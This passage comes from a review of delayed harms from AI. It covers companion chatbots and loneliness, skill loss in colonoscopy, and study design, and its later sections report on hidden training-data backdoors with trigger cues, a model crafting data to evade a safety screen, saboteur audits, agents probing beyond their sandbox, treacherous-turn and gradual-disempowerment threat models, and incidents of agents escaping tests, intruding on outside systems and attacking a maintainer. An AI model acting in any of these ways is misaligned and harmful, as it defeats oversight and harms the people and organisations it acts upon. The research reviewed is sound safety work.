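The result needs a replication. The p-value for the first difference was 0.03, and the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect an effect three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group earned $80 for abstaining, compared with about $6 for the others. By the end of the break, 14% of the two-week group had left the study, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference in dropout and got similar estimates, but the adjustment can't account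 for reasons for leaving that they didn't measure.

Because many participants had used ChatGPT for a long time, the design can detect effects that took years to build, but only if those effects start to reverse within weeks. Suppose two years of use have made someone lonelier by 0.3 standard deviations, 0.1 because AI replaces conversations today and 0.2 because old friendships have lapsed. Two weeks without AI might reverse the 0.1 but would not restore the friendships. Since people in both groups would have lost friendships this way, comparing the groups would not reveal that loss.

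People who had held their accounts longer benefited more from the break, while daily hours of use made no difference. We would expect this if the effect accumulates over years. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, and the researchers couldn't randomise when people opened their accounts.

### A year of companionship

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. The four surveys were four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 participants took part in all of them, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

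In a year-long study by Folk and Dunn, people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company by the next, and people who increased that use tended to feel more isolated in the survey after that. However, the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people with less connection still tended to turn to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The study mainly compared each survey with the next, so it was best suited to detecting effects that appear within about four months.

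Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362.5 days later. After adjusting for well-being at the start and for later chatbot use, they found no significant direct link between how intensively people had used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51).

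They did find small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03, through continued use. Each of these figures is the product of two associations:

early use → later use → later well-being

For intensity of use, the first association was 0.43, so heavy users tended to remain heavy users. The product of the two associations was −0.03, so the second must have been roughly −0.07. A user who began one standard deviation above the average in intensity would then end the year with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower than an average user's by this route.

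The causal interpretation depends on the second association, but Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and well-being for it in the same survey. A user might be content at the start, lose a partner in month eight, and spend the following months unhappy and talking to a chatbot. That person would have high use and low well-being in the second survey, although the chatbot caused none of the unhappiness. Adjusting for well-being at the start wouldn't correct for this, because the change came later. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that low well-being can lead to chatbot use, since isolation predicted later use on both of their measures.

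Zhang and colleagues also suggest that chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with other people. They measured that time in the second survey too, so the data can't show whether people saw their friends less because they used a chatbot or the other way around. The two-week break from ChatGPT is better evidence for displacement because the researchers controlled who stopped.

#### Why it matters that 63% did not return

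About 60% of the original participants had left the survey platform before the second survey, so the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than 90% took part again. Most of the loss therefore did not come from people refusing to answer, which is somewhat reassuring, but heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a model of who returns, based mainly on people's answers in the first survey. The model can't correct for anything that happened to people after that survey. If 60 of the 1,182 users suffered a severe crisis during the year and only six of them answered the second survey, the rate among those who returned would be 1.4% instead of the true 5.1%. The adjustment might not fix this, because the 54 missing people may have answered the first survey much like everyone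 else.

People who left Character.AI before the study began are also missing, including any whom the platform had quickly harmed. Half of the participants had used it for more than a year at the first survey, so their starting well-being already reflected any harm from their first months. Among those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis counted them as having zero use. If some stopped because the chatbot had hurt them, they would make non-users look worse off and hide part of the harm. The results were similar without these 108 people, which suggests that this was not a large problem here.

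Other evidence on companions points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups, but people who write about their chatbot on Reddit are probably not typical users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. This is an association, and these people may be unhappy for other reasons.

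### Do doctors lose skills when they work with AI?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

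The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the fall is real, then in about one patient in 17, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before.

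Three months is very quick for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, and there are other possible explanations. The earlier and later patients differed in sex and in the use of sedation. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's co-authors, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

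Mori is also a co-author of a Norwegian trial that did not find deskilling, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

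| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the third phase than in the first. The apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the doctors with low detection rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the third phase. If each of the seven doctors counts equally, the average detection rate is 31.8% before AI and 30.1% after.

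Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the Polish result may have come from differences between patients. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a similar loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

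For doctors who are still learning, a stable result can hide a loss. In the less experienced group, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and third phases, and the doctors might have improved in that time if they had practised without AI. If a doctor would have gone from 32% to 38% but stayed at 32%, a comparison with their own past would show no change. The trial had no group that practised without AI over the same months to compare them with.

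Pedersen and colleagues point out that this problem also affects a three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues. After the hospital introduced AI, doctors working without it still found adenomas at the same rate as before. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates did not. The researchers could not separate any effect of the AI from the effect of three years of ordinary experience.

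#### Weighing the loss against the benefit

A loss of unaided skill matters less if doctors nearly always have the AI. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose that gain is real, and so is the Polish loss of 6 points in unaided work. If doctors use AI in a share s of colonoscopies, the average change in detection is:

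8s − 6(1 − s) = 14s − 6

Detection improves overall only if doctors use AI in more than about 43% of procedures. A hospital that used it in only a quarter of procedures would have a lower detection rate than before it had AI.

The 8-point figure could itself be too high. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in some trials, the comparison doctors may already have become worse at working without AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without examining each trial. A large American study is less prone to this problem because its comparison doctors worked at different hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies for veterans and that the device increased detection among doctors at every skill level.

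Detecting more adenomas should eventually mean fewer cancers, which would be a late benefit. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopies that found fewer interval cancers, which appear between one scheduled colonoscopy and the next, in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. But much else about colonoscopy may have changed between those periods. Patients examined in 2025 have also had little time to develop a cancer, so the comparison is fair only if both groups had equally long follow-up.

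### Psychosis and other crises

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for episodes in which people develop delusions or paranoia during long exchanges with a chatbot. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a *JMIR Mental Health* paper by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The researchers cite earlier studies linking emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. They also mention possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

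Chat logs can show a chatbot encouraging one person's delusion, but not how many people would have become ill anyway. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. At a typical annual rate of about 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people, about 250,000 of those users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before.

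If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 2,500 extra cases a year. These could go unnoticed because they would be spread over many countries and mixed in with the 250,000 others.

A case series made up mostly of first episodes of psychosis would not show that chatbots caused them. A first episode can't be a relapse set off by a chatbot, but everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode at some point. As with depression, heavy chatbot use before a diagnosis could be an early symptom, a cause or both.

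To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare how often chatbot users and similar non-users become ill, and record chatbot use from before the first symptoms. Until then, it is reasonable to treat chatbots as a possible trigger in vulnerable people, but nobody can say how often they trigger illness or how long it takes.

### Which late harms have researchers shown?

| Suspected harm | Best evidence so far | Time covered |
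|---|---|---|
| Attachment to warm chatbots | Randomised trial | 4 weeks |
| Less satisfaction with other people after using sycophantic AI | Experiment | 3 weeks |
| Loneliness that eases when people stop using AI | One randomised experiment, small effect | 2-week break, then 2 weeks |
| Loneliness or lower well-being in people who use AI for company | Association, with mixed results | 4 to 12 months |
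| Weaker unaided skill in experienced doctors | Association in one study, not found in another | 3 months with AI; several months after it |
| Psychosis and suicide | Individual cases | Unknown |
| Skills that people never develop because they learned with AI | Conjecture | None |

Experiments have shown only the first three, and all three appeared within about a month. No experiment has yet shown a harm that first appears months after the use that caused it. The two-week break produced the closest result to a delayed effect. When the break ended, people who had given up AI felt no more competent or autonomous than the others, but two weeks later they felt more so, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. The delay may be real, or the result may be due to chance, since Zhao and colleagues tested many outcomes.

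The last row may matter most for people who start using AI young. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined randomised trials in trainees and found that they detect more adenomas while the AI is on. None of those trials tested the trainees later without it. A doctor who has used AI since the first day of training has no record of working without it beforehand, so a before-and-after study could not show what that doctor failed to learn. Researchers would need to compare such doctors with doctors who trained without AI, who will become harder to find.

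## Which harms can stay hidden in models, agents and software, and could they be catastrophic?

A trainee doctor's missing skills take years to show because people learn slowly. A fault in an AI system can also go a long time without harming anyone, because it may take effect only after an unusual prompt, during a very long task or when the system's memory is full. How long the fault stays hidden depends more on how people use the system than on how much time passes.

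### Flaws from training data

Developers screen training data partly to keep models from learning harmful behaviour. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested such a screen at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers would reject. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the screen, and Anthropic also uses other defences. The test showed a gap in one defence but did not measure how often harmful data gets through by accident.

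Screening each dataset separately can also miss a problem that arises only when datasets are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on data that had little effect alone. When they added clean data, the models learned a hidden behaviour that appeared mainly when the prompt contained a particular cue. In a harmless version, the cue made one model answer in German 72% of the time. In a harmful version, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the cue and stayed about the same under a normal prompt. A tester who didn't know the cue would probably have found nothing. Commercial models are far larger, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in them.

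Suppose a cue occurs in 1 in 10 million prompts. Testers who try 100,000 prompts before release have a 1% chance of seeing it. After release, it will appear about once a day in a product that handles 10 million prompts a day, but only about once in three years in one that handles 10,000 a day. Someone then has to recognise the problem. If the cue raises the rate of bad answers by only 9 percentage points, as in the harmful version, it causes one extra bad answer in about every 11 appearances. A cue tied to the future would be even harder to find, because no number of current users can reveal a model that misbehaves only when a prompt mentions an event that has not happened yet.

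Audits before release can find flaws that are less hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not trained to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Three saboteurs are a small sample, though. An audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three 5% of the time.

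### Agents over a long run of work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files and running commands. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 200 agents as a cohort study follows people. The agents ran on nine different models. Each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for 3,600 runs in total, with a notebook that carried over from one task to the next.

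The exposure was "curiosity", which Jiang and Colditz defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. The outcome was "probing", which meant going beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents probed in 18% of tasks. After adjusting for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, agents that had opened an unneeded file earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing of agents that had never opened one (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the link is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing, but the interval for that estimate runs from 5% to 38%.

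Opening the spare files may not cause agents to probe. An agent that gets stuck might open the spare files first and then search elsewhere, in which case removing the files would do little to reduce probing. Researchers could test this by removing the spare files for a random half of the agents and comparing how often each half probes.

This study's main result links two events within a single task, and its follow-up ended after 18 tasks, so it can't show what a year of work does to an agent. Probing did not become more common over those 18 tasks; its odds changed by a factor of 0.98 per task (0.95 to 1.01). Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the rest.

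A second cohort, of 106 agents, did show a kind of drift. These agents looked at the data before choosing a method in 83% of their first ten tasks, but in only 68% of the next ten. Agents that looked at the data first more often tended to make fewer errors on the following task. Yet the share of wrong or missing answers hardly changed, from 31% to 29%, so someone monitoring only the answers would not have noticed the drift.

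Failures can also accumulate without any change in the agent. If each step of a task succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, a task of H steps succeeds with probability:

r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, at a constant rate, completes 98% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that this constant-rate formula fitted better than two others in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, agents had to follow a hidden chain link by link. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none of those seven succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, was still perfect at four links but succeeded only 13% of the time at 16, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.

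These were older models, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks. Mittal also measured agents' success rather than the harm they cause. The paper's forecasts for longer tasks are less reliable than its measurements. It predicts 24% success at 100 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but the formula gives practically zero for those numbers.

#### When agents remember

An agent that stores notes from earlier work can misuse them later, even if nobody attacks the system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

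Such violations can increase over time for reasons other than memory. The researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the months before it collapsed in 2001. Even an agent without memory committed more violations as time went on, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted only violations that they could trace to the memory and that an agent without memory did not commit.

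In two simulated offices, memory designs that searched widely through old notes led to violations on between 30% and 50% of requests, up from lower rates earlier. With a design that relied on recent notes, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests likely to cause trouble, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use, but a random sample of requests showed the same upward trend.

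They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. As routine notes built up, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. The test used only 20 workflows, so one case changes the rate by five percentage points.

This kind of harm can be detected early because the agent has to retrieve the wrong note before misusing it. A monitor that checked the retrieved notes caught 97% of violations in the simulated medical practice, but its reported scores imply that nearly half of its alarms were false.

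None of these experiments ran for months. The closest example of a long delay in real time is one that *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites. An agent in commercial use worked reliably for weeks, then got worse after its system condensed its memory.

### Defects in AI-written code

Defects can stay in software for decades. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of public records of security flaws. They found that severe flaws that had survived in widely used code for a decade or more were reported several times more often in 2026 than before. This was probably because AI tools had become much better at finding them, just as more cervical smears may have revealed more precancerous changes in DES daughters. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a flaw's age is also a poor guide to its danger, since attackers may have no way to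 reach it.

Nobody knows how long defects in AI-written code stay undiscovered, because most of that code is at most a few years old.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked 464,900 detectable problems that AI assistants had introduced into public software projects. Automated checks still found 22.7% of them in the latest version of the code. Among problems more than nine months old, the share was 22.8%, so developers seem to fix most problems early and leave many of the rest. About nine in ten of the problems made the code harder to maintain without necessarily causing it to fail. But the assistants also introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study did not measure how long problems in human code last, so it can't show that problems in AI code last longer.

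Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared AI code with human code, but they measured changes rather than defects. They followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until someone changed each line or the study ended. In the main analysis, lines attributed to AI agents lasted somewhat longer than human ones (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), though the difference was not significant when every line counted equally. Bug fixes made up 36% of the later changes to AI code and 33% of those to human code. These results are good evidence against the idea that AI code is disposable, but weaker evidence that it is sound, because a line may stay unchanged when nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

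There is better evidence that AI tools can make software harder to maintain later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted the AI programming tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. That gain had disappeared after two months, but automated checks still produced 30% more warnings and the code was still 41% more complex. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work. A company that evaluated the tool after a month would have seen a large benefit and little of the harm.

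These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and newer tools may write simpler code or cope better with complex code. Comparisons with developers who work without AI will also become harder. *Echoes of AI* (2025), which tests how easily developers can extend code that others wrote with AI, suggests it may be one of the last studies with many participants not yet fundamentally affected by AI assistants.

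### One decisive event or a slow accumulation?

A model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects, far more than a programmer's bad habit usually affects. Whether faults on that scale could lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) depends partly on how such a catastrophe would happen.

Many accounts centre on a single event in which a very capable AI system permanently escapes human control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that this might happen without warning. A system that understands its situation and has goals that conflict with its developers' goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to act only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". On this account, the harm stays hidden until the system is powerful enough, so a long record of good behaviour offers little reassurance.

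If a safe system and a treacherous one would behave equally well for now, good behaviour is not evidence for either. The case for treachery must therefore rest on other evidence, such as how training shapes a model's goals. Critics also object that the system would have to keep its hidden goal through repeated training and conceal it in every test. Current audits can't settle the matter, because the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues caught were not trained to hide.

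The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an alternative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In her accumulative account, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption. These harms reinforce one another and weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

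Suppose a society suffers one major shock every ten years and fails to recover from 1 in 1,000 of them. Over 50 years, its chance of collapse is about 0.5%. If accumulated damage raises the failure rate to 1 in 20, that chance rises to about 23%. Between shocks, nobody would see the difference, and after a collapse investigators might blame the shock alone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions without a shock or a hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human work, they need people less, and people lose much of their power to make these institutions respond to them. Losses in one area make the others worse, since people with less economic power also have less political influence. Eventually people may be unable to regain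 that influence, even if each AI system has done what its owner wanted.

One objection to both slow accounts is that people would have time to notice and repair the damage. Societies have recovered from world wars and pandemics, and have often passed new laws after new technologies caused harm. This objection applies the low-stakes argument to a whole society, and it holds only if people can repair damage faster than it occurs. If a harm is common, appears late and has many possible causes, people may not recognise it for years.

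Serious harm can also fall far short of irreversible harm. Unemployment and manipulated elections could make life much worse for decades without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit each describe plausible mechanisms, but nobody has measured how close any society is to a point of no return. People might also keep their votes and property and use AI to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these rights depend on institutions that may no longer need the people who hold them. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues give a date, so ten uneventful years would not refute either account.

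Slow damage could also make a decisive event more likely. For example, a hostile system could do more harm in a country that already relied on AI to run its power grid and write its software. Slow damage should produce many smaller harms that researchers can study before it becomes catastrophic, even if they struggle to identify the cause, while a decisive event might happen without any earlier harms to study.

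### Harms without a first case to learn from

Epidemiologists learn from people who have already been harmed. Herbst and his colleagues linked a rare cancer to DES by studying eight patients, and their discovery protected later pregnancies. This approach can't protect anyone if the first case is an unrecoverable catastrophe.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety too. People have used modern chatbots for about four years. If the annual risk were constant, four years without a catastrophe would let us rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 53% a year. Having more users would not lower this figure, because they all share one world. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, since the systems keep changing. For extinction, the record is biased, because anyone able to examine it will find that extinction has not happened.

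Developers therefore have to rely on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. One reason it gives is experience with earlier models, but that experience covers only flaws that have already been discovered. The report also relies on the company's knowledge of how it trained the models and on an alignment assessment. It acknowledges as a limitation that a model's capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

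#### Which precursors could be counted?

The remaining option is to study precursors, the smaller events that might come before a catastrophe. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library after he rejected its code.

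Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August at the earliest. The transcript already showed the intrusion, but an earlier search had missed that set of transcripts, so this was a reporting delay and not latency.

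How rare these intrusions appear depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases again but no others as severe, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions, or 1 in 47,000. This second rate is about 2,500 times higher and is more useful for judging what happens when a model has an opportunity to intrude.

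| Possible precursor | Evidence so far | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into outside systems | Four cases in Anthropic's search | Whether a more capable model could cause irreversible damage |
| Agents go beyond their assigned files | 18% of tasks in Jiang and Colditz's test environment | How often this happens in real work, and how often it does harm |
| Severe old flaws in widely used software | Reports several times more frequent in 2026 than before, according to Lbath and colleagues | How many flaws remain, and how many attackers already know of them |
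| People lose influence over institutions | No agreed measure | At what point the loss becomes irreversible |

For the last row, researchers could track how many important decisions people still make themselves, how often they overrule an AI system and whether they could run essential services without it. None of these measures would give early warning of a treacherous turn.

#### From precursor to catastrophe

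The expected number of catastrophes in a year is the product of two quantities:

precursors per year × chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe

Counting precursors gives their number, but not the chance that each one leads to catastrophe. Suppose there are n precursors in a year and no catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that any given precursor leads to catastrophe is probably below 3/n. Multiplying this by n gives 3, so the record is compatible with up to three expected catastrophes a year, whether there were 100 precursors or 10 million. The count alone adds nothing to what people already knew from a year without a catastrophe.

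Engineers can estimate the risk of catastrophe better if they split the path to it into steps and study each one. An agent might have to break into a system, take control of something important, avoid detection and then do damage that nobody can repair. If each of these four steps had a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. Tests can provide estimates for the early steps, but nobody can observe the last one and learn from it afterwards.

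The steps may also share a cause. In its large search, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If a flaw made a model more likely both to attack and to overlook attacks, treating the two as independent would understate the risk.

A steady count can also be misleading. In the harmful experiment by Clarke and colleagues, misaligned answers more than doubled when the cue was present but did not increase under the normal prompt, so a developer who counted only ordinary conversations would have had no warning. Checking the count against later outcomes can reveal such failures for harms that recur, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

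Precursors are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. All four Claude intrusions happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Developers can correct that error without such an estimate.

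## What can experiments and early indicators reveal about late harm?

Researchers can measure harms such as depression or lost skills by experiment if they follow people for long enough, because these harms would affect many people at different times, whereas a catastrophe might happen only once. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares the short experiments common so far to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

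### The long-run holdout

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that does not receive a new system, kept for comparison with the people who do. In the tutoring case, the company could run one like this:

1. Before the release, it chooses the outcomes to measure, such as marks in a test without the assistant.
2. It randomly picks some pupils to stay on the old version and gives everyone else the new one.
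3. It records each pupil's group and every model version the pupil uses.
4. It measures the same outcomes in both groups, in the same way, until the assumed latency has passed.
5. It compares the groups as it first assigned them, even if some pupils have switched.

Leaving out the pupils who switched would bias the comparison, because pupils who look for a better tutor probably differ from those who don't.

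Because its members never had the exposure, a holdout can also reveal lasting damage, which the two-week break from AI assistants could not.

Facebook has run a holdout long enough to see an early result reverse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that hold back low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

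Each participant has to stay in the same group throughout the experiment. If the company assigns accounts rather than people, a pupil who opens a second account may switch groups unnoticed. The system also changes. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies often keep adding features for one group in a long experiment, so the result reflects a whole series of changes. To learn about a single version, the company would need a third group that stays on that version for years, apart from security fixes.

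The new system must also have little effect on the holdout, and AI makes this difficult. Parikh and colleagues point out that one person's use of an AI system can change what an algorithm shows that person's friends, and that an AI system may judge the insurance claims of people who have never opened a chatbot. In a school, pupils with the new tutor might pass its answers to classmates in the holdout. If the tutor harms both groups, the comparison will understate the harm. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils.

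Finally, someone has to collect outcomes after the trial ends. Researchers could trace the daughters of women in the 1950s DES trial because records of who had received the drug survived. A company testing an AI product would need to ask participants at the start for permission to contact them later or to look up their exam or health records. It would also need to arrange for someone else to hold the data if it closes.

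### How many people does a holdout need?

Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 each year without the new system and 2 in 1,000 with it. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance that the study detects the difference. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in the holdout and 47 among users of the new system.

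This counts only the one year in which the harm can appear. If the latency is 24 months, the study has to follow everyone for three years, and the first two years add nothing to the comparison.

Dropout increases the number further. If 30% of people leave, each group has to start with 23,500 / 0.7, or about 33,600. If 63% leave, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the number is about 63,500. These figures assume that people who leave have the same risk as people who stay. If half of the people harmed by the new system stopped responding, while everyone harmed in the holdout stayed, both groups would show about 1 case per 1,000, and a larger sample would not correct this.

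Rival products do more damage to the comparison. Suppose a share c of the holdout uses a rival's assistant with the same risk. The holdout's risk rises to (1 + c) per 1,000, so the difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − c) per 1,000. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required number rises quickly:

| Share of the holdout using a rival | People per group, no dropout | People per group, 30% dropout |
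|---|---|---|
| None | 23,500 | 33,600 |
| 30% | 52,800 | 75,400 |
| 50% | 109,700 | 156,700 |

Even the largest of these numbers is only about 0.16% of the users of a product with 100 million users. If the company also recorded outcomes for millions of people on the new system, it could use a smaller holdout, of about 13,000 people in the simplest case. A hospital using a tool with 5,000 patients could not detect this harm unless it pooled its data with many other hospitals.

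If 90% of people in the holdout used rival chatbots, however, each group would need about 3 million people. The holdout would then measure only how much worse one product is than its competitors, not how chatbots in general affect people.

Assigning whole schools to limit spillover also requires a larger sample. If each school has 500 pupils and outcomes within a school have a correlation of 0.01, the study needs 280 schools in each group, or about six times as many pupils as it would need if it assigned them individually. Whether the spillover is a worse problem than the larger sample depends on how much the pupils influence one another.

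### Releasing a system in random order

Many companies would refuse to withhold a product from anyone for years. A staged release gives it to everyone eventually, but at different times. The company divides its users into groups, such as schools or regions, and randomly chooses the order in which they get the product. It records when each group gets the product and which version, and measures outcomes in every group on the same schedule, starting before the first release.

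A company that is limiting its growth while it waits for outcomes already has to decide who goes first, so choosing at random would add little burden.

A staggered release can reveal a delayed harm even when the gap between groups is shorter than the delay. If half the schools get an AI tutor a year before the others and the harm takes 24 months to appear, it will appear in the early schools at month 24 and in the late ones at month 36. Researchers can compare the two groups during the year between, provided someone has kept the release dates and is still measuring. If the delay varies greatly from pupil to pupil, the difference between the schools will be smaller and harder to detect.

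Researchers can learn a lot from a product's release dates long afterwards, as Facebook's early growth shows. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted one college after another, requiring a college email address, until it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this sequence to estimate Facebook's effects on students.

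The researchers first needed to know when each college joined Facebook. Earlier studies had published the dates for the first 100 colleges. For another 675, they looked at archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the colleges that had just joined. The copies were on average a day and a half apart, so most dates should be right to within two days.

The researchers measured outcomes using more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges had given their students since 2000. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so they counted every student at a college with access as exposed. This was reasonable because about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile by September 2005.

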